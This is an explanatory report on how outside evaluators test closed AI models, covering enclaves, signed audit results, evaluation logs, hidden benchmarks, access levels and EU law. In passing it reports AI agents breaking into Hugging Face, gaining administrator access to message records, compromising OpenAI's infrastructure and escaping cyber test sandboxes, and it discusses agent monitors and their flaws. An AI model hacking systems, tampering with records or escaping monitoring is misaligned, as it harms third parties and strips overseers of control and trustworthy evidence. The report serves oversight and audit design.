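If each of the 1,000 biology questions took 16 seconds to answer on an unprotected machine, answering them one after another would take about 4.4 hours, and a fivefold slowdown would stretch this to about 22 hours. An evaluator could probably afford to rent the machine for another day, but the delay would matter more for a test that took weeks. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better tool could turn off the recording only for the layers under examination. They work for the company whose platform Pour Demain used, so they have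 an interest in presenting the slowdown as manageable, though they explain what causes it.

Pour Demain tested speed more than secrecy, because anyone can download the model it used, GLM-5.1. The work shows that existing white-box tools can run on a very large model in an enclave, but not that a provider would let an outsider use them on a closed model.

### Legal agreements, code review and engineering

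The 2024 and 2026 reports both conclude that computing is no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

The published evidence for this is limited. The only detailed timing comes from the 2024 call, where people spent almost 27 minutes on everything except transfer and computing. But the test had only five rows and the model was tiny, so the computing was bound to be quick. Added to the 4.4-hour biology test, the same 27 minutes would be about 9 per cent of the total. The 27 minutes also exclude the time each organisation needed beforehand to get permission to take part, which the researchers had said they wanted to assess. They report no staff hours or negotiating time for the 2026 trial.

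Still, their conclusion is plausible. Evaluators can estimate and tolerate an overhead of a few per cent, or even a fivefold slowdown. It is harder to predict how long a company's lawyers and security staff will take to approve sending a closed model into an unfamiliar system. The review in the 2024 trial was probably easier than it would be for a real evaluation, because nobody had a real secret to lose.

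Engineering was also an obstacle. Google would have had to rewrite parts of Gemini's inference code before AVERI could inspect all of it, and more lawyers or reviewers would not have changed that. Other providers that use their own specialised operations would face the same work, and might have to repeat some of it as their software changed.

An earlier OpenMined project suggests that the technology can also reduce legal work. Beers and Toner describe how researchers studied recommendations on the French video platform Dailymotion in 2023. The researchers wrote their code with mock data, and Dailymotion approved the code and ran it on the real data, which the researchers never saw. This avoided an extensive legal review. However, only Dailymotion had a secret to protect, so it could read all of the researchers' code before approving it.

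Trask and colleagues want the checks to become as simple as the browser padlock that participants mentioned in 2024. Software could hide the fingerprints and keys from users, but someone would still have to read the enclave's programs at least once. A browser's padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, and an evaluator also needs to know what the programs will do with its questions. The two sides could save time by approving a standard evaluation program and reusing it with new questions, as long as neither side changed the code.

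CAISI, a US government evaluator, has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to enable secure AI evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

### Larger models, agents and independent hosts

The 2026 trial used a single GPU, and Pour Demain used eight. NVIDIA says its B200 and B300 systems support enclaves across up to eight GPUs. Even at one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need at least two servers of the size Pour Demain used.

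Trask and colleagues next plan to try enclaves that span many machines, along with a way to hide the model's architecture. Spreading a model across machines creates a new risk, because the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how the model works. In their 2024 report, they said that researchers still had to study and address this risk. Beers and Toner were more optimistic in 2025. They wrote that the foundational research problems had been dealt with and that scaling up would mainly take engineering. Their view fits a model on one server better than one on a large cluster.

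Neither OpenMined trial tested an agent. In such a test, the model could run in the enclave and exchange encrypted commands and results with a practice network on the evaluator's machines. This would hide the task from the provider, which split hosting can't do. The host would still see when each message passed, and a long run would give it much more timing information than a single answer.

The provider also couldn't watch the agent's commands. Isaac and colleagues say double-blind evaluation is particularly important in cybersecurity, but the containment failures of 2026 happened in cybersecurity tests. An automatic monitor inside the enclave could stop an agent that tried to leave the practice network. The two sides would have to agree on the monitor's rules beforehand, and neither trial included such a monitor.

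Microsoft hosted public assets in the 2024 trial, and Google hosted its own model in the 2026 trial, so neither trial combined real secrets with an independent host. A trial that did would require a provider to let its weights run on a machine that another organisation controls.

The reports on the two trials also describe no attempt to steal the model or the questions, and all the participants wanted the evaluation to work. An attack by specialists with physical access to the machine would be a much harder test. Google could have commissioned one on its own hardware without exposing real weights or prompts.

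## What can an outsider check afterwards?

The parties to an evaluation can check some things while it runs. Regulators, courts, customers and other researchers usually arrive later and have only the records. In November 2026, for example, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can only order a company to hand over logs that exist, and it needs some way to tell whether they are complete.

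### Logs and signed statements

The provider's logs can contain the most evidence. They can show which version of the model answered, with which instructions and filters, and what it wrote. But the provider can edit them, delete them or hand over only a selection. A no-logging agreement helps keep the evaluator's questions private, but it also deprives a later investigator of this evidence. One compromise would be to encrypt the logs with a key that only an enclave holds, and have the enclave run only those queries on the logs that both the provider and the evaluator have approved.

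The evaluator's logs contain the prompts it sent, the answers it received and the marks it gave. Another researcher could use them to check the marking, but they don't prove that the model wrote the answers, because anyone could fabricate a transcript. Publishing the logs would also reveal the test questions.

An enclave can produce an attestation whose signature anyone can check against the chip maker's certificate years later, without help from the provider or the evaluator and without seeing the weights or the questions. But the attestation covers only what the enclave measured, and an outsider can learn little from a fingerprint without knowing which file it belongs to.

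| Arrangement | What remains afterwards | Who could falsify or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| API, public or privileged | Provider's logs, if it keeps any, and evaluator's transcripts | Each side, for its own records |
| Embedded evaluators | Provider's internal records, and the notes that evaluators may take out | Provider, for nearly everything |
| Full copy, open-weight model | The public weights and evaluator's transcripts | Evaluator, but others can repeat any test it publishes |
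| Split hosting | Provider's logs, evaluator's transcripts and sandbox records | Each side, for its own records |
| Enclave | A signed statement and whatever the approved software exports | Host and hardware vendor together could forge the statement; whoever receives it could withhold it |

When both sides keep a log of the same exchange, an outsider can compare the two. If the sides also swapped fingerprints of their logs on the day of the test, either could prove it if the other later altered its log.

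### A public register of results

*Attestable Audits*, by four researchers at the University of Cambridge, proposes putting signed results in a transparency log, a public register designed so that nobody can quietly change or remove an entry. The procedure covers both the test and the later use of the model:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. If the model is too large for the test enclave, another enclave makes a compressed version and publishes a signed statement with the fingerprints of both versions.
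3. The test enclave starts and publishes a signed report of its software. The provider and the auditor check this report, then upload the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave, and computes one overall result.
5. The enclave publishes the result in the register with a signed statement that ties it to the fingerprints of the model and the test. It then shuts down.
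6. When a customer wants to use the model, a new enclave downloads these statements. The provider loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the fingerprint doesn't match.
7. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

The customer can keep that last statement. If a model that passed a safety test gives dangerous advice, the customer can use the statement to prove to a regulator that the advice came from the audited model. The researchers suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could also prove in court which model was driving when an accident happened.

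For this to work, the chip has to sign the result along with the fingerprints of the model and the test. The researchers describe it that way, but in their pseudocode the chip signs only the fingerprints. A system built exactly from the pseudocode would let someone report a false score alongside a valid signature.

The prototype ran on CPUs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU. The researchers tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic answers). For comparison, they ran the compressed model outside an enclave and a 16-bit version on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

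| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to the reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave barely changed the scores and slowed the model by about 10 per cent, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Running without a GPU reduced speed and raised the cost far more. The reported cost of 21.7 times that of a GPU is for the CPU without an enclave; with the enclave, it was about 48 times. At these rates, 1,000 biology answers of 800 tokens each would take five days and cost about $46 in the enclave, compared with just over an hour and $1 on the GPU. The GPU enclaves that NVIDIA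 and others have since measured would remove most of this difference.

Compression is a harder concern to dismiss, because the register can prove that someone made the small model from the large one but not that the two behave alike. Here, their MMLU scores differed by more than seven points. A customer who uses the full model would be relying on a test of a somewhat different model.

The prototype also relied on Amazon as both host and hardware vendor, so Amazon alone could have forged a result. The researchers suggest repeating the test in enclaves from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. But each enclave would hold the model and the test, and a flaw in any one could leak both.

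### Is the tested model the one customers use?

Few customers use a model through an enclave that checks its fingerprint. Most see only a product name, which an evaluation report may use for a different version of the model.

A provider could narrow this gap by publishing a fingerprint of the weights with every evaluation report. This would not reveal the weights, and the provider could not later claim that the evaluator had tested another file. But customers can't compute the fingerprint of a file on the provider's server themselves. An enclave can compute it each time it loads the model. An embedded evaluator or a regulator could compute it during an inspection, although the provider might change the file the next day. Otherwise, evaluators have to compare answers statistically, which Brundage and colleagues include among the checks for a moderately thorough audit.

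A fingerprint is also a crude test of whether anything important has changed. Altering one parameter out of a trillion produces a completely different fingerprint, even if the model behaves the same. And if a developer changes a filter, the product can become much more dangerous while the fingerprint of the weights stays the same.

| Change after the test | Fingerprint of the weights | What happens to the claim |
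|---|---|---|
| Further training | Changes | The result describes an older model |
| Compression to save money | Changes | The result may still hold, but someone has to compare the versions |
| A weaker filter | Stays the same | A claim about the product's safeguards no longer holds; a claim about what the bare model can do still does |
| A new tool, such as web access | Stays the same | The test may understate what the model can now do |

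The provider could publish a fingerprint of the whole configuration, including filters, instructions and tools. But providers sometimes need to change a filter quickly to block a new jailbreak, and requiring a full new test after every change would discourage them from doing so.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with extra reviews after releases or serious incidents and automatic monitoring of the API. A public register could mark old results as expired without deleting them.

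### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in shows how much outsiders can learn from a provider's records and how hard it is to know what is missing from them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' access in detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits.

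OpenAI invited the outside evaluators for two days from 29 July and asked them back twice in August, for six days in all. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure but could ask for data, and OpenAI gave them more data on several occasions.

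OpenAI's choice of transcripts affected what the investigators found. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search, for a total of about 1,300 without duplicates. Cotra told reporters that the team's view of the incident had changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned some of the main facts only on the last day. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have published a less accurate account without knowing it.

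The investigators could test whether the transcripts were complete because OpenAI had also given them a copy of messages that the agents had sent one another. They picked 100 of these messages at random, looked for the transcript that had produced each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the relevant messaging. This is good evidence against large accidental gaps, but weaker evidence against deliberate ones, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records. Hugging Face's server logs would have been a more independent check, but the investigators don't list them among their main sources.

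Wijk and colleagues also couldn't be sure that the agents hadn't altered the records. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the messages, but can't rule it out. OpenAI told them it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they noticed no sign of removals.

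The investigators had too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. METR took no payment for the investigation.

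They also couldn't rerun events with the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers couldn't access it either. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI set the scope at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July onwards. The scope excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. OpenAI covered the longer period in its own report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues neither saw that report before publication nor checked its claims.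 OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The public therefore depends on OpenAI and advisers it chose for an account of the later events.

### How to check a test that nobody can read

Keeping a benchmark secret protects it from contamination, but it also stops outsiders from pointing out wrong answers in the rubric, ambiguous questions or neglected topics, as anyone can with a public benchmark. Even the provider can't tell whether its model failed a question or the evaluator marked its answer incorrectly.

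Rajore and colleagues offer several ways to check a hidden test. In one, the owners of a large question set split it at random, publish one part and keep the other for testing. Critics can then examine the public part, which should have much the same faults as the hidden one, but publishing it also helps providers train for that style of question.

If the evaluator doesn't want to publish anything, an auditor can inspect the random sample of 100 questions described earlier. Rajore and colleagues have the evaluator commit to each question separately before the auditor picks the sample, so that it can't replace bad questions afterwards. The evaluator then reveals to the auditor only the 100 questions picked.

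Checking such a sample reveals a poor test but can miss a few serious errors. If 10 of the 1,000 biology questions had wrong answers in the rubric, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 35 per cent of the time. Ten errors could move a score by one percentage point, which might change which of two closely matched models scores higher.

Checking each question in the sample separately also isn't designed to detect bias in the whole set. All 1,000 questions could be accurate but concern bacteria, with none on viruses. Rajore and colleagues suggest a more general method that could help, in which an enclave runs an agreed checking program on the complete test and reveals only the outcome. The program could count the questions on each topic, for example, without showing anyone a question. But it can find only the faults its developers thought to look for. Public critics can notice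 others, and an evaluator could get some of that criticism later by publishing retired questions.

### Who decides what the public learns

A sound test and complete records don't help the public if one party can suppress the result. OpenAI could redact the August report, but the investigators could describe the terms and say whether the redactions mattered. They declared that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted it. But OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report.

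METR and Redwood had less freedom in a separate pilot, in which they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers cannot allow for any redactions the evaluators had to keep quiet about. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

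Apollo's terms from November are better in this respect, because Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes a further commitment to list the questions that Apollo couldn't assess. The list matters because, as Mother Jones reports, OpenAI can also withhold evidence from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property.

Evaluators may also soften a report even when no one can veto it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and say this influenced some of their drafting choices. They stand by their conclusions, which readers can judge better because of this disclosure. A regulator with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

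With an enclave, the two sides can settle in advance who receives the signed result:

| Recipient | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Provider only | It hides a bad result |
| Evaluator only | It hides a result it dislikes |
| Both | They agree to hide the result |
| Public register | The host blocks the message before it arrives |

If the enclave signs the score, none of these recipients can change it without invalidating the signature. Hiding a result is easier. A provider could run several tests and release only the best. In the Cambridge procedure, the enclave publishes a signed report when it starts. If the register kept these reports, outsiders would notice a test that began but produced no result, though they wouldn't know whether someone had hidden a bad score or the machine had failed.

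A detailed report on a model's ability to make weapons could be dangerous, so full publication isn't always wise. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted version, and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator with the full report could check that the redactions protect secrets and don't just hide embarrassing findings.

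### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust an audit. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the company:

| Level | Evidence required | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of API access to several versions, with written reasoning and word scores; written statements from the company; some staff interviews | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
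| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access; training data; continuous monitoring; cryptographically protected logs; authority to examine anything | Collusion among several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
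| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks with tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

They describe the costs as very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more demand for them.

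A lower-level audit relies on the kind of evidence OpenAI gave METR for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Such answers don't help an auditor detect a lie, but they are useful if the company is honest, and they put its claims on record, so a regulator could later hold the company to them.

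Apollo's four months inside OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, and Apollo can see some of the required records, but its interviews are more restricted. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This weakens interviews, one of the few sources that could reveal a gap in OpenAI's own records.

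The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor has examined a company, whereas an enclave can provide very strong evidence for one narrow claim. A signed score on 1,000 biology questions could form part of an AAL-1 audit, with the auditor taking the company's word for everything else. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing.

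## Which arrangements will providers and evaluators accept?

Most outside evaluations are voluntary, so both sides have to accept an arrangement before it can protect anyone. A provider may refuse to put its model in an enclave, and an evaluator may refuse to send a secret test over an API. Their reasons include more than the fear that weights will be stolen or test questions leaked.

### What a provider gains and risks

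Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits can help a provider gain customers by reassuring businesses and government agencies that hesitate to use AI, and can serve as evidence if the provider ends up in court. Audits could also make insurance easier to get. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from coverage because the risks are new and hard to estimate, and audits would give them data for setting prices.

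Outside testers can also find problems before customers do. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its work with CAISI and UK AISI led to concrete improvements in its systems.

A provider can sometimes get outside help without asking outsiders to run the tests. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them for biological and cyber tasks to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors reviewed this work instead of repeating it, because few organisations had the necessary infrastructure. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

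The provider has to weigh these gains against the risk of theft, which RUSI's matrix rates by type of access, and against other drawbacks. In their January 2026 paper on expanding external access, Charnock and colleagues note that the provider's own staff have to set up the safeguards and supervise the work. A long test can delay a release. Evaluators who work for several providers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and an alarming result can damage a provider's reputation.

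Competition adds to these costs. A company that delays a release for a thorough audit may lose business to one that skips the audit.

### What an evaluator gains and risks

An evaluator wants enough access to a model to reach a reliable conclusion, and the freedom to publish it. These aims can conflict because providers attach conditions to what they reveal. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, an evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval of the text before publishing research based on its work. The outputs of unreleased models count as OpenAI's confidential information. If OpenAI shelved a model because of a bad test result, the evaluator could need OpenAI's permission to explain what it found. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Apollo's later terms are more generous.

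Evaluators may also depend on providers for money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or in credits for its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline the money, which removes one source of pressure, but they still need to be on good terms with the company to get access next time.

Legal liability is another deterrent for auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than AI developers and may face claims out of proportion to their fees. A company could, for instance, sue over a report that lowered its share price. Auditors might decline to audit the riskiest models, for which independent tests are most valuable.

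A model can also harm someone outside the test, as the containment failures of 2026 showed. OpenAI (2026) notes that some cyber evaluations deliberately use lowered safeguards. If a victim sued, a court might have to divide responsibility between the firm that ran the test network and the company that lowered the safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", legal protections for auditors and researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. They warn against a version that would leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable for harm. Companies could offer some protection without a law by promising not to retaliate against researchers who report vulnerabilities.

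### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a provider takes part only if

B > C + p × L,

where B is the benefit of a credible evaluation, C is the cost of staff time and delay, p is the chance that the test leads to a leak of the weights, and L is the loss from such a leak. The evaluator makes a similar calculation about its questions.

The figures below are invented. The provider's benefit is $20 million, its staff time and delay cost $2 million, and a leak of the weights would cost it $5 billion. The evaluator gains $0.8 million after its running costs, and replacing a leaked test would cost it $3 million.

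| | API | Full copy at the evaluator | Enclave at a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the weights leak | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Provider's expected loss from a leak | $0.5m | $50m | $5m |
| Provider's net gain | $17.5m | −$32m | $13m |
| Chance that the test leaks | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Evaluator's expected loss from a leak | $1.5m | $0 | $0.15m |
| Evaluator's net gain | −$0.7m | $0.8m | $0.65m |

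The provider refuses to hand over a full copy of the model, and the evaluator refuses to use the API. Both accept the enclave, although it is neither side's first choice. If the evaluator didn't mind revealing its questions, they could use the API instead.

The provider would refuse if it thought the chance of a leak from the enclave was above 0.36 per cent, and nobody can measure that chance well. The calculation also leaves out most of the harm to the public if thieves used the model for cyberattacks, because the provider would bear only part of that harm.

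Now suppose the provider sees a 20 per cent chance that the test will produce a damaging public result, which would cost it another $100 million. This takes $20 million off its expected gain in every arrangement. It would then expect to lose $2.5 million by using the API and $7 million by using the enclave. It would expect to lose $2 million even if the enclave could never leak, so better hardware alone wouldn't persuade it to accept the test.

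An enclave might even increase this fear. Over an API, the provider can read the questions and answers during the test and prepare for a bad report. If the enclave sends the results only to the evaluator, the provider may get no warning until the evaluator contacts it.

Letting the provider block publication would reduce its risk but make a good result less convincing. Giving the provider time to fix a flaw before publication would preserve more of the evaluation's value.

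Refusing an evaluation can also harm a provider. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds information without adequate justification. If customers treated a refusal to be evaluated the same way, refusing could harm a provider more than taking part. But this would only work if evaluations were common enough for a refusal to stand out.

### What access evaluators have received

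Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most third-party evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Some companies didn't name the outsiders who had tested their models.

A few selected evaluators got considerably more access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints and some of its own results. Some also received the model's written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards or a promise that OpenAI would not retain their data. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned to text.

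Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. But they relied on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements like those Trask and colleagues mention.

Evaluators often had little time. Apollo and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Release schedules and the cost of supervision are more likely reasons for such deadlines than fear of theft, since four weeks of queries over an API would put the weights at little more risk than one week would.

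### The three proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (ALs) to make such differences easier to describe. They surveyed public evaluation reports, past access arrangements and existing standards, then searched research on open-weight models for methods that companies hadn't yet offered to outsiders. They sorted the methods using earlier literature, discussions with experts and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access.

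Each level includes everything in the one before it:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, written reasoning, and the option to turn filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, word probabilities and filter scores | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, and full access to the filters |
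| Information | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, safeguards, and statements about the company's own tests | Tool and sampling settings, and details of how the company ran its tests | Detailed contents of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" methods |
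| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the test |

The match with the Code is partly the researchers' interpretation. The Code asks signatories to provide the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the reasoning those versions write out, for outside monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. The inference is sensible, but a company could dispute it.

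Basing the levels on current practice can also make them too lenient, because when companies share little, they help keep "best practice" low. The time requirement partly avoids this problem because it comes from the Code rather than from what companies have done, so an evaluation that lasted less than a week would not meet even AL1.

The researchers say that AL2 is achievable and unlikely to pose significant security risks. But AL2 includes word probabilities, which can expose part of a model's design, and the researchers also warn that leaked fine-tuning details could help attackers. Their claim about AL2 therefore depends on controlled access and evaluators who protect what they learn.

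Deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and picks the right one 60 per cent of the time. To estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, an evaluator would need to ask the question about 370 times. An evaluator that can see the probability the model gives each possible word can read the rate from one response. But these probabilities save less work in a long agent task, where the model can succeed or fail in many ways.

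### What the industry offers and what evaluators ask for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, said in August 2025 that it supports outside assessments "where appropriate", to complement a company's own tests, not replace them. It considers them most valuable for new safeguards and for models near or past a threshold of dangerous ability. It also says assessors should show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any.

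The Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for tests that assessors design themselves. It says only that a version with limited safety training may "potentially be helpful", a weaker position than UK AISI's. The Forum also worries about cost and says the field needs a sustainable source of funding. It adds that few organisations can do this work well.

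The AI Evaluator Forum, which develops standards for outside evaluations, has published minimum conditions called AEF-1. As Charnock and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues describe them, they include the following:

- The evaluator gets enough technical access to assess the particular property it is testing, along with relevant information about training, earlier results and known vulnerabilities.
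- The evaluator can fine-tune the model if customers can.
- The evaluator's pay doesn't depend on its findings, and it discloses any financial dependence on the provider.
- The evaluator chooses its own methods and criteria.
- The report names the evaluator and describes the scope of the test and any limits on access or publication.

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive the minimum information necessary, and AEF-1 requires sufficient access. In a well-planned test, the same access could satisfy both. It is harder to settle who decides what is necessary. If the provider decides, it can leave out evidence that the evaluator didn't know to request, but if the evaluator decides, the provider may have to reveal secrets that turn out to be irrelevant.

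Providers have also published advice for evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends how to design valid tests. In its later summary of the playbook, OpenAI says evaluators increasingly need to disclose which system they tested, what tools and resources it had, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked the results. These details would help readers judge the evaluator's work. Under AEF-1, readers would also learn what the provider did not let the evaluator see or publish.

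### What European law requires

The EU can demand access that a provider would not volunteer. Article 92 of its AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the provider is complying with the Act if the information already gathered is insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and providers that fail to give access may face fines.

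The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access must suit the evaluation's purpose, but it can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and everything the provider's employees can see. The Commission can set a deadline and minimum speeds for the connection, so a provider can't comply by offering a service too slow to use.

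The Commission can also order a provider to stop logging the Commission's access where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Unlike an ordinary evaluator, it could check compliance by demanding access to the hosting computers and looking for logs, though the questions would still pass through the provider's servers.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider the expert's ties to AI companies, including contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the appointment of experienced evaluators such as Apollo and METR, which both have agreements with OpenAI, though the regulation doesn't automatically exclude them. Providers can object to an expert if they give reasons, but they can't veto the appointment.

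None of these rules fixes whose computers the evaluation must run on:

| Rules | Who can get access | What they can get | Who hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its appointed experts | Access through an API or other technical means, including source code | Not specified |
| Implementing regulation, Article 2 | The Commission and its appointed experts | Anything up to the weights, the hosting computers and employee-level access | Not specified, but the Commission sets the conditions in each decision |
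| Code of Practice, as Charnock and colleagues describe it | Outside evaluators working with signatories | "Appropriate" access and information, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations | Not specified in the provisions they cite |

"Access to model weights" could mean examining them on the provider's servers or receiving a copy. The Commission could probably also ask for an enclave, since it can specify the technical means and conditions. A provider might argue that the evaluation didn't require a full copy.

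Providers can also have more to fear from an evaluation under the Act than from a critical report by a non-profit. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a provider has broken the Act, the Commission can temporarily keep the model off the market.

### Better technology or a legal duty?

Some researchers expect privacy technology to persuade more providers to take part. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL3 could be suitable where such tools reliably protect the model. Google owned the computers used in the 2026 Gemini trial, so the trial doesn't show that an enclave would persuade a provider to send its weights to someone else.

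Providers have given evaluators short deadlines and insisted on approving publications even when the weights stayed on the providers' own servers, so technology that protects the weights can't solve those problems. Enclaves may have more effect on evaluators than on providers, because evaluators can use secret tests in them that they would never send over an API. As enclaves become easier to use, they should also require less coordination than they did in the trials.

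Brundage and colleagues think market pressure will help but doubt it will be enough. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., don't prioritise selling to businesses, so customers have little influence over them. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. Experience in other industries is mixed. Companies pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify consumer products because some buyers avoid uncertified ones. American aviation leaders supported the 1926 law that introduced certification because they thought the industry couldn't reach its commercial potential without safety standards. But the United States didn't require medicines to be approved before sale until after a drug had killed more than 100 people in 1937.

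If governments required audits by law before there were enough qualified auditors, companies might comply with superficial audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest starting with public procurement, so that governments would buy AI for health care or defence only from companies that had passed an audit. That would avoid imposing audits on the whole industry at once, but it wouldn't reach developers that don't sell to governments.

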